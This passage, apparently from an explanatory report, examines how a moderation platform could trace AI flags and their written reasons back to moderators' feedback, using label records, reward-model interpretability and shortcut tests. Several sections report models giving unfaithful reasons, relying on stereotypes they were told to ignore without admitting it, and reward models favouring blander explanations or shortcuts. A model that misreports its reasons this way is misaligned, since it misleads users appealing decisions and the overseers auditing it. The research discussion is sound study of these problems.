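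Another approach is to ask whether a reason helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave a second model an input and the first model's answer, and asked it to predict the answer on a similar input, with and without the first model's reason. They measured the share of possible improvement that the reason delivered:

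(accuracy with reason − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reason for the leftovers flag raised someone's accuracy on similar posts from 80% to 86%, it would close 0.06/0.20, or 30%, of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, reasons closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. They are therefore informative, and more so than sceptics of written reasons might expect.

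However, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points when the researchers substituted a reason from a model in a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, say) that had given the same answer. The difference suggests that models have some special knowledge of their own decisions, but around nine-tenths of the benefit came from having any sensible reason.

Between 5% and 15% of the reasons were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped. Reasons helped least on these dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. Moderating a joke is arguably more like the dilemmas, since it also involves contested values, though the study didn't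 include social media posts.

Models can also contradict their own reasons for calling a post toxic when questioned about them. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, asked four models to justify their verdicts and then asked whether each reason was enough on its own to make a post toxic. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, upheld its full list of reasons more than 90% of the time but usually failed to uphold them individually. This tests consistency rather than what caused the verdict, since a model could consistently defend a false reason.

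### When feedback shapes the reason too

If the platform trains its system to write reasons, it will probably reward good ones, but the reward model can score only the text it is given. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) showed how this can go wrong. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to fill in a missing "his" or "her" in sentences that mentioned a profession, and told it not to rely on stereotypes. When they used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the profession rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

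Training with DPO on the reward model's choices had a similar effect. In seven of eight comparisons, the trained model relied more on information it had been told to ignore, without a matching rise in how often it admitted doing so. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by also telling the reward model whether removing that information changed the answer.

Reward models can also favour vague explanations over accurate ones. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026), presented at the EACL conference, studies explanations of why posts are offensive. One of its examples, a joke that dark humour is like a job because not everyone gets it, relies on a racial stereotype about unemployment. An explanation has to mention that stereotype to show why the joke is offensive.

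The study used 30,899 posts that people had already labelled for offensiveness, the group targeted and the stereotype implied. Four language models explained each post three times: from the post alone, with the offensiveness label, and with the group and stereotype as well. This produced 370,788 explanations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the explanation based on more information did better. The human figures cover only the offensive posts in a sample of 200 offensive and inoffensive posts.

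| Who or what compared them | Label vs post alone | Stereotype vs post alone | Stereotype vs label |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 60 | 59 |
| ArmoRM, a general reward model | 62 | 49 | 28 |
| URM, a general reward model | 58 | 44 | 23 |
| Language models as judges | 19 | 18 | 11 |
| HARM, the new reward model | 73 | 87 | 79 |

People tended to prefer the explanations that drew on the stereotype, but the general reward models usually scored these lower than the explanations based on the label. Sanitised explanations received rewards 37% higher on average. Vecchi and colleagues attribute the models' scores to safety training, and rewards rose with inoffensive language and fell with negative sentiment. These correlations don't rule out other differences between the explanations as the cause.

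The human preference was also weak. People put all three explanations of an offensive post in the expected order only 21% of the time, compared with about 17% for random ranking. HARM's high scores are less impressive than they look because its training rewarded the same order that the test counted as correct.

The study compared finished explanations and did not train a model to write new ones. If a platform used one of the general reward models to train a model to write explanations, we would expect the reasons to become blander. A user might read that her post contained "concerning language" when the system had reacted to the word "murder". The feedback would then have shaped both the flag and its explanation, and a bland explanation would not be evidence about the flag.

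### What a perfect answer would leave out

Suppose the platform had a decision explanation that passed every test and showed that the system gives more weight to "murder" aimed at a relative than to the silliness of the leftovers, in this post and in all similar ones. An engineer could have produced that explanation after deleting every record of the moderators' labels, so it wouldn't show whether the moderators taught the system this rule or the starting model already followed it, as the one at platform B did.

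If moderators did teach the rule, the explanation would not show which of them were responsible or whether they meant to. They may have decided that jokes about murder should be removed, or they may have flagged a series of real threats that happened to contain the word. To find out, the platform would need the labels and the instructions moderators were following when they labelled the posts.

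## Recording the feedback so that it can be explained

A platform has to record how its labels are made while the moderators are working, including which moderators chose "flag" on a given afternoon and which instructions they were reading. Engineers could retrain a lost model, at least approximately, but nobody could reconstruct these details later.

### A complete record of one label

The leftovers joke is not in the training data, because the user posted it after training had finished. The records that matter for the appeal are those of similar posts. This is one of them, again invented:

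| Item | Stored value | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label number | 20418 | Did a particular training run use this label? |
| Post | "I'll strangle my flatmate if she takes my charger again" | Did moderators label anything like the user's joke? |
| Candidate verdicts | "flag", "allow" | What could the moderator choose between? |
| Author of each candidate | None (fixed options) | Was she judging a verdict or a model's wording? |
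| Label | "flag" is better | Which way did this label pull? |
| Strength and reason | Slight; "can't guess at tone" | Was she following a rule she disagreed with? |
| Labeler | M-0372, team A | What would change without this person or team? |
| Guideline version | 4.2 | What would change under other instructions? |
| Time | 11 March 2026, 15:42, fourth hour of shift | Did labels drift during shifts or after a rule change? |
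| Help from a model | None | Was the choice her own? |
| All votes on this post | 7 "flag", 3 "allow" (labels 20411–20420) | Did moderators agree? |
| Use in training | Merged into one "flag" label for run 9 | What did the model learn from? |

The last item matters because a label in the database may never have been used to train the model. Lambert notes that teams that buy preference data in batches tend to throw out more of the early batches because of quality problems.

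Which model wrote each candidate matters more for systems that write reasons, since a moderator might prefer a "flag" verdict only because one model explained it better. Lambert also explains that teams try to collect comparisons on outputs from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because each model writes in its own way.

Each training run needs its own record of the label order, the random seeds and the checkpoints (saved copies of the models). The checkpoints should include the starting model, the reward model, the final policy and some copies from partway through reinforcement learning. Giving the leftovers joke to the starting model and the final policy would show whether training raised the probability of flagging it, as at platform A, or left it unchanged, as at platform B.

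Few public datasets contain this much detail. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, is one of the fuller ones. It has 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each with two judgements from experts and two from crowdworkers, and records the strength of each preference. It also identifies each of its 227 labelers by a code, and *RE-PO* (2025) used these codes to estimate how reliable each labeler was.

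*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) proposes standard fields for describing a dataset's labelling process, including the instructions, the number of labels per item and the labellers' demographics. A platform could use the format to summarise its records for an auditor, but tracing a flag would still require the individual records.

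### What a majority vote hides

Seven of the ten moderators who read the charger post preferred "flag". If the platform stores only the majority verdict, the record looks the same as if all ten had agreed, and it can't be used for the comparisons that a feedback explanation depends on. For example, if four of the seven "flag" votes came from team A, removing that team leaves a 3–3 tie, but nobody could work that out from the majority verdict alone.

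Merging the votes changes the model as well as the record. Suppose moderators vote 7–3 to flag every joking threat. A reward model trained on all the votes learns a reward gap of about 0.85, or log(0.7/0.3), in favour of "flag". With merged labels, every example is a "flag", so training keeps widening the gap.

Under the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of "flag" by e^(gap/β). If the starting probability is 0.2 and β is 0.5, the separate votes give a probability of about 0.58. If the merged labels raise the reward model's predicted preference for "flag" to 0.99, the policy's probability exceeds 0.999, even though the moderators only mildly preferred "flag".

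Splits like this are common. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disagreements were only about whether a post was hate speech or offensive. In the rest, at least one crowdworker chose "normal", so the disagreement was closer to a choice between flagging the post and allowing it. These posts made up more than a quarter of the test set.

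A model trained on the majority labels was right about 80% of the time when the crowdworkers had agreed and 58% when they hadn't. Some of that gap is inevitable, because no model can reliably match a majority that might have changed with one different crowdworker. More worryingly, the model's confidence averaged 0.71 on the posts it got wrong at the boundary between hateful and offensive. Training on the share of votes for each label instead lowered this average to 0.65 but didn't significantly improve accuracy.

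Disagreement is also common when people compare chatbot answers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that labelers preferred opposite answers in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, another public dataset, even after setting aside pairs with only slight preferences. HelpSteer2's successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), shows less of this disagreement because it keeps only the three judgements of each pair that agree most, and drops the pair if even those are too far apart. This may make the training data cleaner, but anyone who used it to measure disagreement would underestimate it.

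Storing each moderator's reason makes disagreements easier to interpret. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, labelers reviewed their disagreements. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of the comment. A platform could reduce errors by training its moderators better, but where readings differ, it would have to decide which one to follow.

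Discarding disagreement can also make training less effective. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of handling conflicting ratings when using DPO to make language models less toxic. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229 and taking a majority vote by 0.158. Using only the answers on which all raters agreed lowered it by just 0.039. A shortage of data may partly explain that last result, since ratings differed for 85.3% of answers. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because averaging leaves only one rating per answer and did nearly as well as keeping them all.

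### Modelling each moderator separately

Jury learning keeps labellers separate until the final decision. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model combines information about a comment's text, the labeller and the groups she belongs to, to predict how she would rate a comment that nobody has labelled.

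Someone at the platform then specifies a jury, such as six moderators from team A and six from team C. The software draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict. When Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries, the moderators' choices changed 14% of classifications. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual labelers were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

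Muhumuza and colleagues had less success with a model that had a separate output for each of 106 labelers. It was only 54.5% accurate on contested posts. However, they averaged all the outputs equally, which merged the labelers' views again at the last step, so this result is weak evidence against a deliberately chosen jury.

A jury might predict that team A's moderators would probably flag the leftovers joke and team C's would not. This prediction about the moderators would explain the user's flag only if the platform had used the jury to make the decision, because their labels may have affected an ordinary policy quite differently.

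### Whether a moderator's condition affects her labels

Jury learning assumes that a moderator judges the same way all day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that labels shift with the labeler's condition. They suggest that people under sustained strain start to prefer chatbot answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally. The direction of the shift is harder to predict for moderation. After reading real threats for three hours, a moderator might take the charger post more seriously or barely react to it.

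Random good and bad days would mostly cancel out over many labels, but a shift shared by many moderators would not. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, strain affects 20% of labels and makes each 15 percentage points more likely to favour one answer. An even split becomes 53 to 47, which adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. With β at 0.5, a policy that would otherwise choose the two answers equally often chooses the favoured one 56% of the time.

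Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 labelers work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 labelers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF labelers.

Preference datasets record the prompt, the two answers and the label, often with a timestamp and sometimes with an ID for the labeler. They usually don't record the labeler's condition, what she had already read, how long she had worked, her breaks or the support she had. An auditor would have to estimate her exposure to distressing material from its share of her recent work, and the length of her session from the timestamps.

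The hypothesis would gain support if a moderator's labels drifted during a session, particularly after distressing posts, or if many moderators' labels shifted together when their workload changed. The drift would have to remain after the auditor accounted for the topic of the posts, the model version and changes to the guidelines. The hypothesis would be weaker if accounting for these factors removed the drift, or if no drift appeared within sessions.

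Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested their predictions on data. They plan a pilot on three versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open language model, but the pilot would only check whether their measures of emotional style work. Testing their most direct prediction, that the preference for validating answers grows with exposure, requires records that only companies have.

The public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, so it supports the premise better for our moderators than for people who compare chatbot answers. It shows that the work is distressing, but not that distress changes labels. A platform could test this by giving moderators the same few posts at random points in their shifts and comparing the labels.

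### Establishing that the feedback was human

Language models now grade much of the preference data used in training, as GPT-4o did for the open model OLMo 2. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI preferences used to train the latest models is unknown. A platform that buys labels from a vendor may not know the balance in its own data either.

Labels are weak evidence of who made them. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, trained software to distinguish human judgements from those of language models using only the scores and the text being judged. On comparisons of chatbot answers, the software reached an F1 of 63.9% for single judgements and 85.0% for batches of 16 from the same source. Removing the strength of each preference from the scores lowered F1 from 72.9% to 57.7%. A choice between "flag" and "allow" is as coarse as a preference without its strength.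 Larger models and those that people rate more highly were also harder to detect, so this method will probably become less useful.

The platform therefore has to establish the source of each label when it collects it. Its labelling tool can record which account made each choice, how long the choice took, and whether the tool displayed a model's suggestion. These records wouldn't show that a moderator had pasted posts into a chatbot on her phone. The platform could compare her usual labels with those from supervised sessions, since they may differ if she relies on a chatbot and can't use one there. If the source is still unclear, the platform should record it as "unknown" rather than "human".

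When feedback came from both people and an AI model, the explanation should state how many choices each made. If moderators made 260 of the 400 choices about joking threats and a language model made the rest, "Our moderators taught the system to flag such jokes" would overstate the moderators' role. The platform could write, "Moderators made 260 of the 400 choices about posts like yours, and an AI model made the other 140." It should separately count choices that moderators made after seeing a model's suggestion. To claim that the moderators' choices changed the verdict, the platform would have to compare the system with one trained without those choices.

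### Protecting the moderators

A record that lets people trace a flag to one moderator also exposes her to blame for it. Replacing her name with a code only partly solves this, because a colleague might recognise her from her shifts or personal details. The dataset that Gordon and colleagues used includes each labeler's gender, race, education, political affiliation and age, whether she is a parent, and whether religion is important to her. Their interface displays a juror's background alongside her ratings. This background is useful for choosing a jury, but a user who is angry about a hidden post should not see it.

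The platform can choose between several kinds of code:

| Code in the record | What the platform can still do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent code, with names in a separate restricted file | Retrain without one person; study long-term exposure | Anyone with both files can identify her |
| Permanent code that the platform deletes after the appeal period | Trace individual labels during appeals | Later audits of individuals |
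| New code for each shift | Look for drift within a shift | Removing one person's labels; studying long-term exposure |
| Team code only | Retrain without a team | Any analysis of individuals |

A permanent code with restricted access is probably the best choice for a platform that expects serious audits. The platform can still limit published results to teams or guideline versions. Leaving out individual results loses little information, because retraining ranks individuals poorly and a single label rarely changes a verdict.

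Records of hours and breaks create a more difficult conflict, because an auditor needs them to look for signs of strain but a manager could use them to punish slow work. The platform could keep them out of performance reviews and give the auditor only approximate values, such as "fourth hour of shift". It could also limit how much distressing material each moderator sees and provide psychological support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that such measures may improve the labels as well as the moderators' wellbeing.

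Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that people from the communities that hateful posts target should help label those posts. They acknowledge that these labelers would repeatedly read abuse aimed at people like themselves, and they call for fair pay, voluntary participation, content warnings and mental health support. A moderator who volunteers should also be free to keep her background out of the record, even though jury learning could then not select her as a member of that community.

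## Describing what the feedback rewarded overall

Even with the platform's records, an auditor can't keep thousands of labels in mind, so she needs a summary such as "moderators preferred to flag posts that name a violent act, joking or not". The platform can base that summary on the labels, on the reward model's scores or on the trained policy. The resulting summaries can differ, because a reward model may fail to learn a preference that moderators expressed, and a policy may learn one that they didn't.

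### Testing features that someone has named

The simplest method is to choose some features, mark which posts have them, and compare the labels. Here are 830 invented labels:

| Kind of post | Posts | Moderators preferred "flag" |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, names a violent act | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| Joking, names a violent act | 400 | 300 (75%) |
| Serious, names no violent act | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Joking, names no violent act | 130 | 10 (8%) |

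A logistic regression summarises the table in one formula, in which each feature is 1 if the post has it and 0 if not:

P(flag) = sigmoid(−1.39 + 3.58 × violent act − 1.10 × joking)

Naming a violent act multiplies the odds of "flag" by about 36, and joking divides them by 3. The auditor's statement is true because moderators flagged most posts that named a violent act, whether or not they were jokes. Adding that joking made no difference would be wrong.

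Researchers have for years used preference data to test for particular features, as Sharma and colleagues did in 2023 for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured four features of the chatbot answers in HH-RLHF: length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt, and whether the answer was a refusal. They trained ten language models as reward models, first on the text alone and then with the four features added. They scored the models by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of chosen and rejected answers. No model reached 0.74 from the text alone. Adding the features improved all ten models, and the best reached 0.84.

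Each feature had only a weak effect by itself, but combinations mattered. A platform that tested "joking" and "violent act" separately could likewise miss a rule that moderators applied only when a post had both.

### Letting software find the features

A regression can test only the features that someone thought to include. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that finds features without such a list. In the version used by *What's in My Human Feedback?*, it works like this:

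1. An embedding model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, but no single number has an obvious meaning.
2. The encoder, the first half of the autoencoder, computes 32 feature values from the list. It keeps the largest few, about four per text, and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder, the second half, tries to rebuild the original list. Each feature has its own fixed pattern of 1,536 numbers, and the decoder multiplies each pattern by the feature's value and adds up the results.
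4. Training adjusts both halves to bring the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original.

The autoencoder does not use the labels. Because it can use only about four features for each text, training favours patterns that recur across many texts, such as a joking tone. The features have no names, so a person or a language model has to read texts in which a feature is strong and describe what they have in common.

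The study covered seven preference datasets. The researchers subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's, so that the features captured how the two answers differed. GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a description of it. A smaller model then read 300 other pairs and judged which answer fitted the description better. The researchers kept a description only if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in each dataset passed this test. The average correlation across all the features was 0.33, so it is safer to treat the descriptions as approximate.

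The researchers used the labels only after this, in a regression that controlled for the difference in length between the answers. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, while formatting such as headings and lists raised it by 19.

Across five of the datasets, the features predicted the labels with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. For HH-RLHF the figures were 0.587 and 0.789, so a short list of features left out most of what could be predicted there. In the Community Alignment dataset, some people wrote down why they preferred an answer. Of these explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the strongest features, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. Three outside researchers rated 47 of the features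 and found all of them clear and 41 helpful.

A description can be accurate for a whole dataset and still be wrong about many of its labelers. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 48 points, but an estimated 18% of labelers preferred paragraphs. Similarly, "Moderators preferred to flag joking threats" could be accurate overall even if a minority of moderators preferred not to flag them.

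Our platform can't copy this method exactly. Its two candidates are always "flag" and "allow", so the difference between them is the same in every pair and the features have nothing to describe. Instead, the platform should train the autoencoder on the posts and regress the labels on the posts' features. It would still need a varied set of posts, because if every joking threat that moderators saw contained a violent word, no analysis of their labels could show how they would have treated a joking threat without one.

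### Writing principles that reproduce the labels

A third way to describe the labels is to have a language model write principles that would lead to the same choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) takes its name from constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback by following written principles. The inverse method starts with the feedback and works back to the principles.

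A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes principles that might explain the choice. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each principle to the labelled pairs, marking any pair to which the principle isn't relevant. The software discards principles that don't help to reproduce the labels and those relevant to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by the number of labels they match minus the number they contradict.

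On our 830 labels, "Flag posts that name a violent act" would match 480 labels and contradict 120, for a score of 360. "Allow jokes" would match 220 and contradict 310, so the software would discard it, even though joking cut the odds of a flag by two-thirds in the regression. "Allow jokes that name no violent act" would match 120 and contradict 10, so the software would keep it if the model proposed it. The 10% rule could also cause trouble, because joking threats are probably a tiny share of everything moderators label. The platform should therefore run the method on threats alone.

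Findeis and colleagues tested a set of principles by giving them to a model, asking it to label pairs that hadn't been used to write them, and measuring how often its labels matched the human ones. One test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. In each run, the researchers used 65 pairs to write the principles and another 65 to test them.

GPT-4o agreed with the original labels about as often without the principles as with them, because it already shared most of these people's preferences. High agreement was therefore poor evidence that the principles explained anything. When the researchers reversed all the labels, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of them with the principles and 27% without them, so the principles clearly carried information about the labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so a low score can also mean that the model applied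 them badly.

Most language models would flag a serious threat without any instructions, so a platform that tests principles this way should always report how well the model does without them.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the principles leave out information, and that different lists may summarise the same data. *What's in My Human Feedback?* compared principles with sparse autoencoder features on five datasets, using ten of each per dataset. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles for LMArena covered its users' preference for unsafe answers over refusals. The principles still added information when the researchers combined both lists, and they tended to be broader than the features. An auditor could use principles for a first overview and autoencoder features to look for surprises.

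### Telling a correlation from a reason

All three methods find features that correlate with the labels, but these can be very different from the labelers' reasons. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 points. Three-quarters of the labelers described themselves as politically centre or left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers read the answers, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question, so the labelers were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. For example, one person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and received advice about renting or buying second-hand.

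The same mistake is easy to make with threats. Suppose another platform has these 800 labels:

| Kind of post | Posts | Moderators preferred "flag" |
|---|---|---|
| Violent verb and human target | 380 | 342 (90%) |
| Violent verb only ("I'm going to murder this pizza") | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Human target only ("I know where my brother parks") | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Neither | 380 | 38 (10%) |

The four rows show that a violent verb made no difference to whether moderators flagged a post once we know whether the post had a human target. Moderators flagged 86% of posts with a violent verb and 14% of those without one, so an engineer who looked only at verbs would wrongly conclude that moderators objected to violent language.

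Including both features in the regression would reveal this, but only because 40 posts have one feature without the other. Without those posts, nobody could separate their effects, however many labels the platform collected. A regression also can't rule out a third feature that the engineer didn't measure. Perhaps moderators cared about how specific the threat was, and posts with a human target tended to contain more specific threats.

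To separate a reason from a correlated feature, the platform has to change the posts. An engineer could write two versions of each post that differ only in the verb, send each moderator one version at random, and compare how often moderators flag each version. If replacing the violent verb doesn't change that rate, the verb wasn't their reason. She should then repeat the test, changing the target instead of the verb. Asking moderators for their reasons is also useful, but it provides weaker evidence because people often describe their reasoning inaccurately.

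This experiment concerns the moderators, and its result may not hold for the model. *What's in My Human Feedback?* points out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused people's choices. The reward model on this second platform could learn to penalise violent verbs because they usually accompany human targets. It could then be true that the labels taught the system to penalise violent verbs, even though it would be false to say that moderators objected to them.

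### Reading the reward model's scores

To find out which features the reward model uses, an engineer can build one whose scores are easier to take apart. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the score a weighted sum:

reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Each z is the strength of one feature in the text, and each w is a weight that the model learns from preference data. A positive weight means that the feature raises the score.

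If the platform had such a model, the engineer would take the difference between each feature's strength for "flag" and its strength for "allow", then multiply it by the feature's weight. On the leftovers joke, a feature for violent acts might contribute 1.8, one for harm to a relative 0.7, and one for joking −0.3. These add up to the reward gap of 2.2. Doing the same for thousands of posts would show which features raise the score for "flag" most often.

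Zhang and colleagues started with Llama 3 models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations in the model's middle layer (the numbers it computes as the model reads), using 50 million passages of web text. They then removed the layers above the middle layer, attached the encoder and froze it, and trained the lower layers and the weights on about 80,000 preference pairs. This training changes what enters the encoder, so a feature's meaning can shift. GPT-4o therefore wrote the descriptions afterwards, using texts on which each feature was active in the finished reward model.

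One feature with a negative weight was described as "derogatory and offensive". It was active on a joke in which a bartender tells his customers they are "all a bunch of sausages", and on advice to live frugally under false names, which is suspicious but hardly derogatory. The description fits loosely, so a platform that showed it to a user as the reason for a low score would be claiming too much.

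Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could control the model through its features. Multiplying the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of the preferred answers to safety questions and barely affected other answers. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because changing a weight in a weighted sum can only affect texts in which that feature is active. The test therefore showed that the feature was active mainly on the preferred answers to safety questions, but not why people preferred them.

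The readable design did not make the model less accurate. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model nearly twice its size. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4.

*SparseRM* (2025) also builds a reward model on sparse features, which it selects for their connection with a particular preference. For TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the ten most prominent features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B included "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". Jokes often contain untrue statements, so a joking feature may well help to identify false answers even if nobody rejected those answers for being jokes.

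A platform that already has a reward model can train a sparse autoencoder on that model's activations instead of building a new model. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* does this with a 7-billion-parameter model to find the features that most raise or lower the reward. *SAFER* (2025) uses the same approach to find safety features, then uses them to guide how it corrupts or cleans the preference data. This connects the features to training more directly than a description can.

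### Testing the reward model for shortcuts

A reward model may predict people's preferences well by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the quality they wanted. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, call this a shortcut. The best-known shortcut is length. If people's preferred answers tend to be longer, a reward model can learn to favour long answers even when they are no better. It can learn to favour an agreeable tone in the same way.

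The lengths of "flag" and "allow" differ too little to matter, but the reward model could learn to rely on the length of the post. If most of the real threats in the training data were short and most of the jokes were long, it could do well by favouring "flag" on short posts. The leftovers joke has only ten words, so its length would raise the score for "flag".

An ordinary test wouldn't reveal this, because short posts would mostly be threats in the test data too. Following the definition Ye and colleagues use, the engineer should make a second test set in which length is unrelated to the label. It could contain equal numbers of short jokes, long jokes, short threats and long threats. If accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, the reward model would probably be relying on length or something closely related. She could check this by adding a harmless sentence, such as "It's raining here today", to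 the leftovers joke and seeing whether the reward gap shrinks.

Ye and colleagues also propose a way to train reward models that rely less on shortcuts. It includes a penalty that grows with the squared correlation between the rewards and each suspected shortcut in a batch of examples. Someone has to name the shortcuts first, though a language model can help to measure the subtler ones. The penalty may also remove useful information, such as length if long posts really are less likely to be threats.

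### Looking for the feedback in the trained policy

Even a complete account of the reward model would not show what the policy learned from its scores. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tried to infer this from the policy's activations and compare it with the original feedback.

The researchers used small models, with up to 2 billion parameters. In one task, three models learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They trained each model by reinforcement learning, chose the five layers that had changed most, and trained sparse autoencoders on those layers' activations.

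Next they wrote sets of three sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They measured how far the activations for "great" and "awful" were from those for "okay", and made the distance positive for the positive word and negative for the negative one. They trained a probe, a simple model that predicts this signed distance from the activations. Finally, they compared the probe's predictions for individual words with the VADER ratings.

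The predicted order of the words barely matched the order of the ratings. The rank correlations were between 0.02 and 0.09, where 1 would mean the same order, and only the highest was statistically significant. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, classifying 76% to 92% correctly. One mistake was "precious", which people had rated +2.7 and one model's probe scored −0.81.

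The policy may have failed to learn that "precious" earned a reward, or the probe may have misread what the policy learned. Marks and colleagues found that errors were larger for words the model generated less often. This fits the idea that a policy learns little about words it rarely generates, but it doesn't rule out a weak probe.

In two other tasks, the researchers used DPO to train models to be either helpful and harmless or deliberately toxic. The probes only had to distinguish text that matched the feedback from text that went against it, and they were right at least 99.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models had absorbed the feedback, because a model trained on a great deal of text can probably distinguish toxic from polite writing before it receives any feedback. In the sentiment task, the researchers compared their probes with an untrained one. A better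 comparison would be a probe trained on the starting model's activations. If it did equally well, the probes' accuracy would reflect what the model had learned before the feedback, as at platform B.

Their check on the features was more informative because it changed the policy's behaviour. GPT-4 described the features in the sentiment models and picked out those related to the task, and the researchers set these to zero. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and did not change in the third. The features therefore had a small effect on what two of the models wrote, though the researchers say their method doesn't explain how the features produce this effect.

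An engineer at our platform can start by comparing the flag probabilities for each kind of post before and after training, which is simpler than using a probe. Probes would help if she suspected the policy had learned something that didn't yet show in its verdicts.

### When labels, scores and behaviour disagree

Here is what such a comparison might show. The figures are again invented, and β is 0.5:

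| Kind of post | Moderators preferred "flag" | Reward gap for "flag" | Policy's flag probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joking threats with a violent verb | 75% | 1.1 | 0.20, then 0.69 |
| Veiled threats | 80% | 0.1 | 0.10, then 0.12 |
| Coded insults | 75% | 1.1 | 0.001, then 0.001 |
| Violent figures of speech ("murder this pizza") | No labels | 1.1 | 0.05, then 0.32 |

For joking threats, the labels, scores and behaviour are consistent. Moderators also wanted to flag veiled threats, but the reward model barely learned this, perhaps because these posts have few words in common. An auditor relying on a summary of the labels would wrongly conclude that the system had learned to flag veiled threats.

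The reward model learned to favour flagging coded insults, but training did not teach the policy to flag them. The starting model flagged these posts only once in a thousand times, so training produced hardly any "flag" rollouts for the reward model to score highly.

The figures of speech show the opposite problem. No moderator labelled one, but the reward model treated them like threats because they contain the same verbs, and the policy learned to do the same. The moderators' feedback did change how the policy judged them, even though the labels contain no preference for flagging jokes about pizza. The sustainability example carries a similar risk, because a reward model trained on those choices could give lower scores to answers about the environment even when someone has asked about it.

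Retraining can show whether a pattern in the labels produced a pattern in the scores. *What's in My Human Feedback?* did this for LMArena, where people usually preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the original labels chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of tests, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, which then chose the safe answer 46.2% of the time. Its accuracy on other subjects did not change significantly.

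That is good evidence that these labels affected how the reward model treated unsafe requests. However, reversing labels is a stronger change than deleting them, and the researchers did not go on to train a policy.

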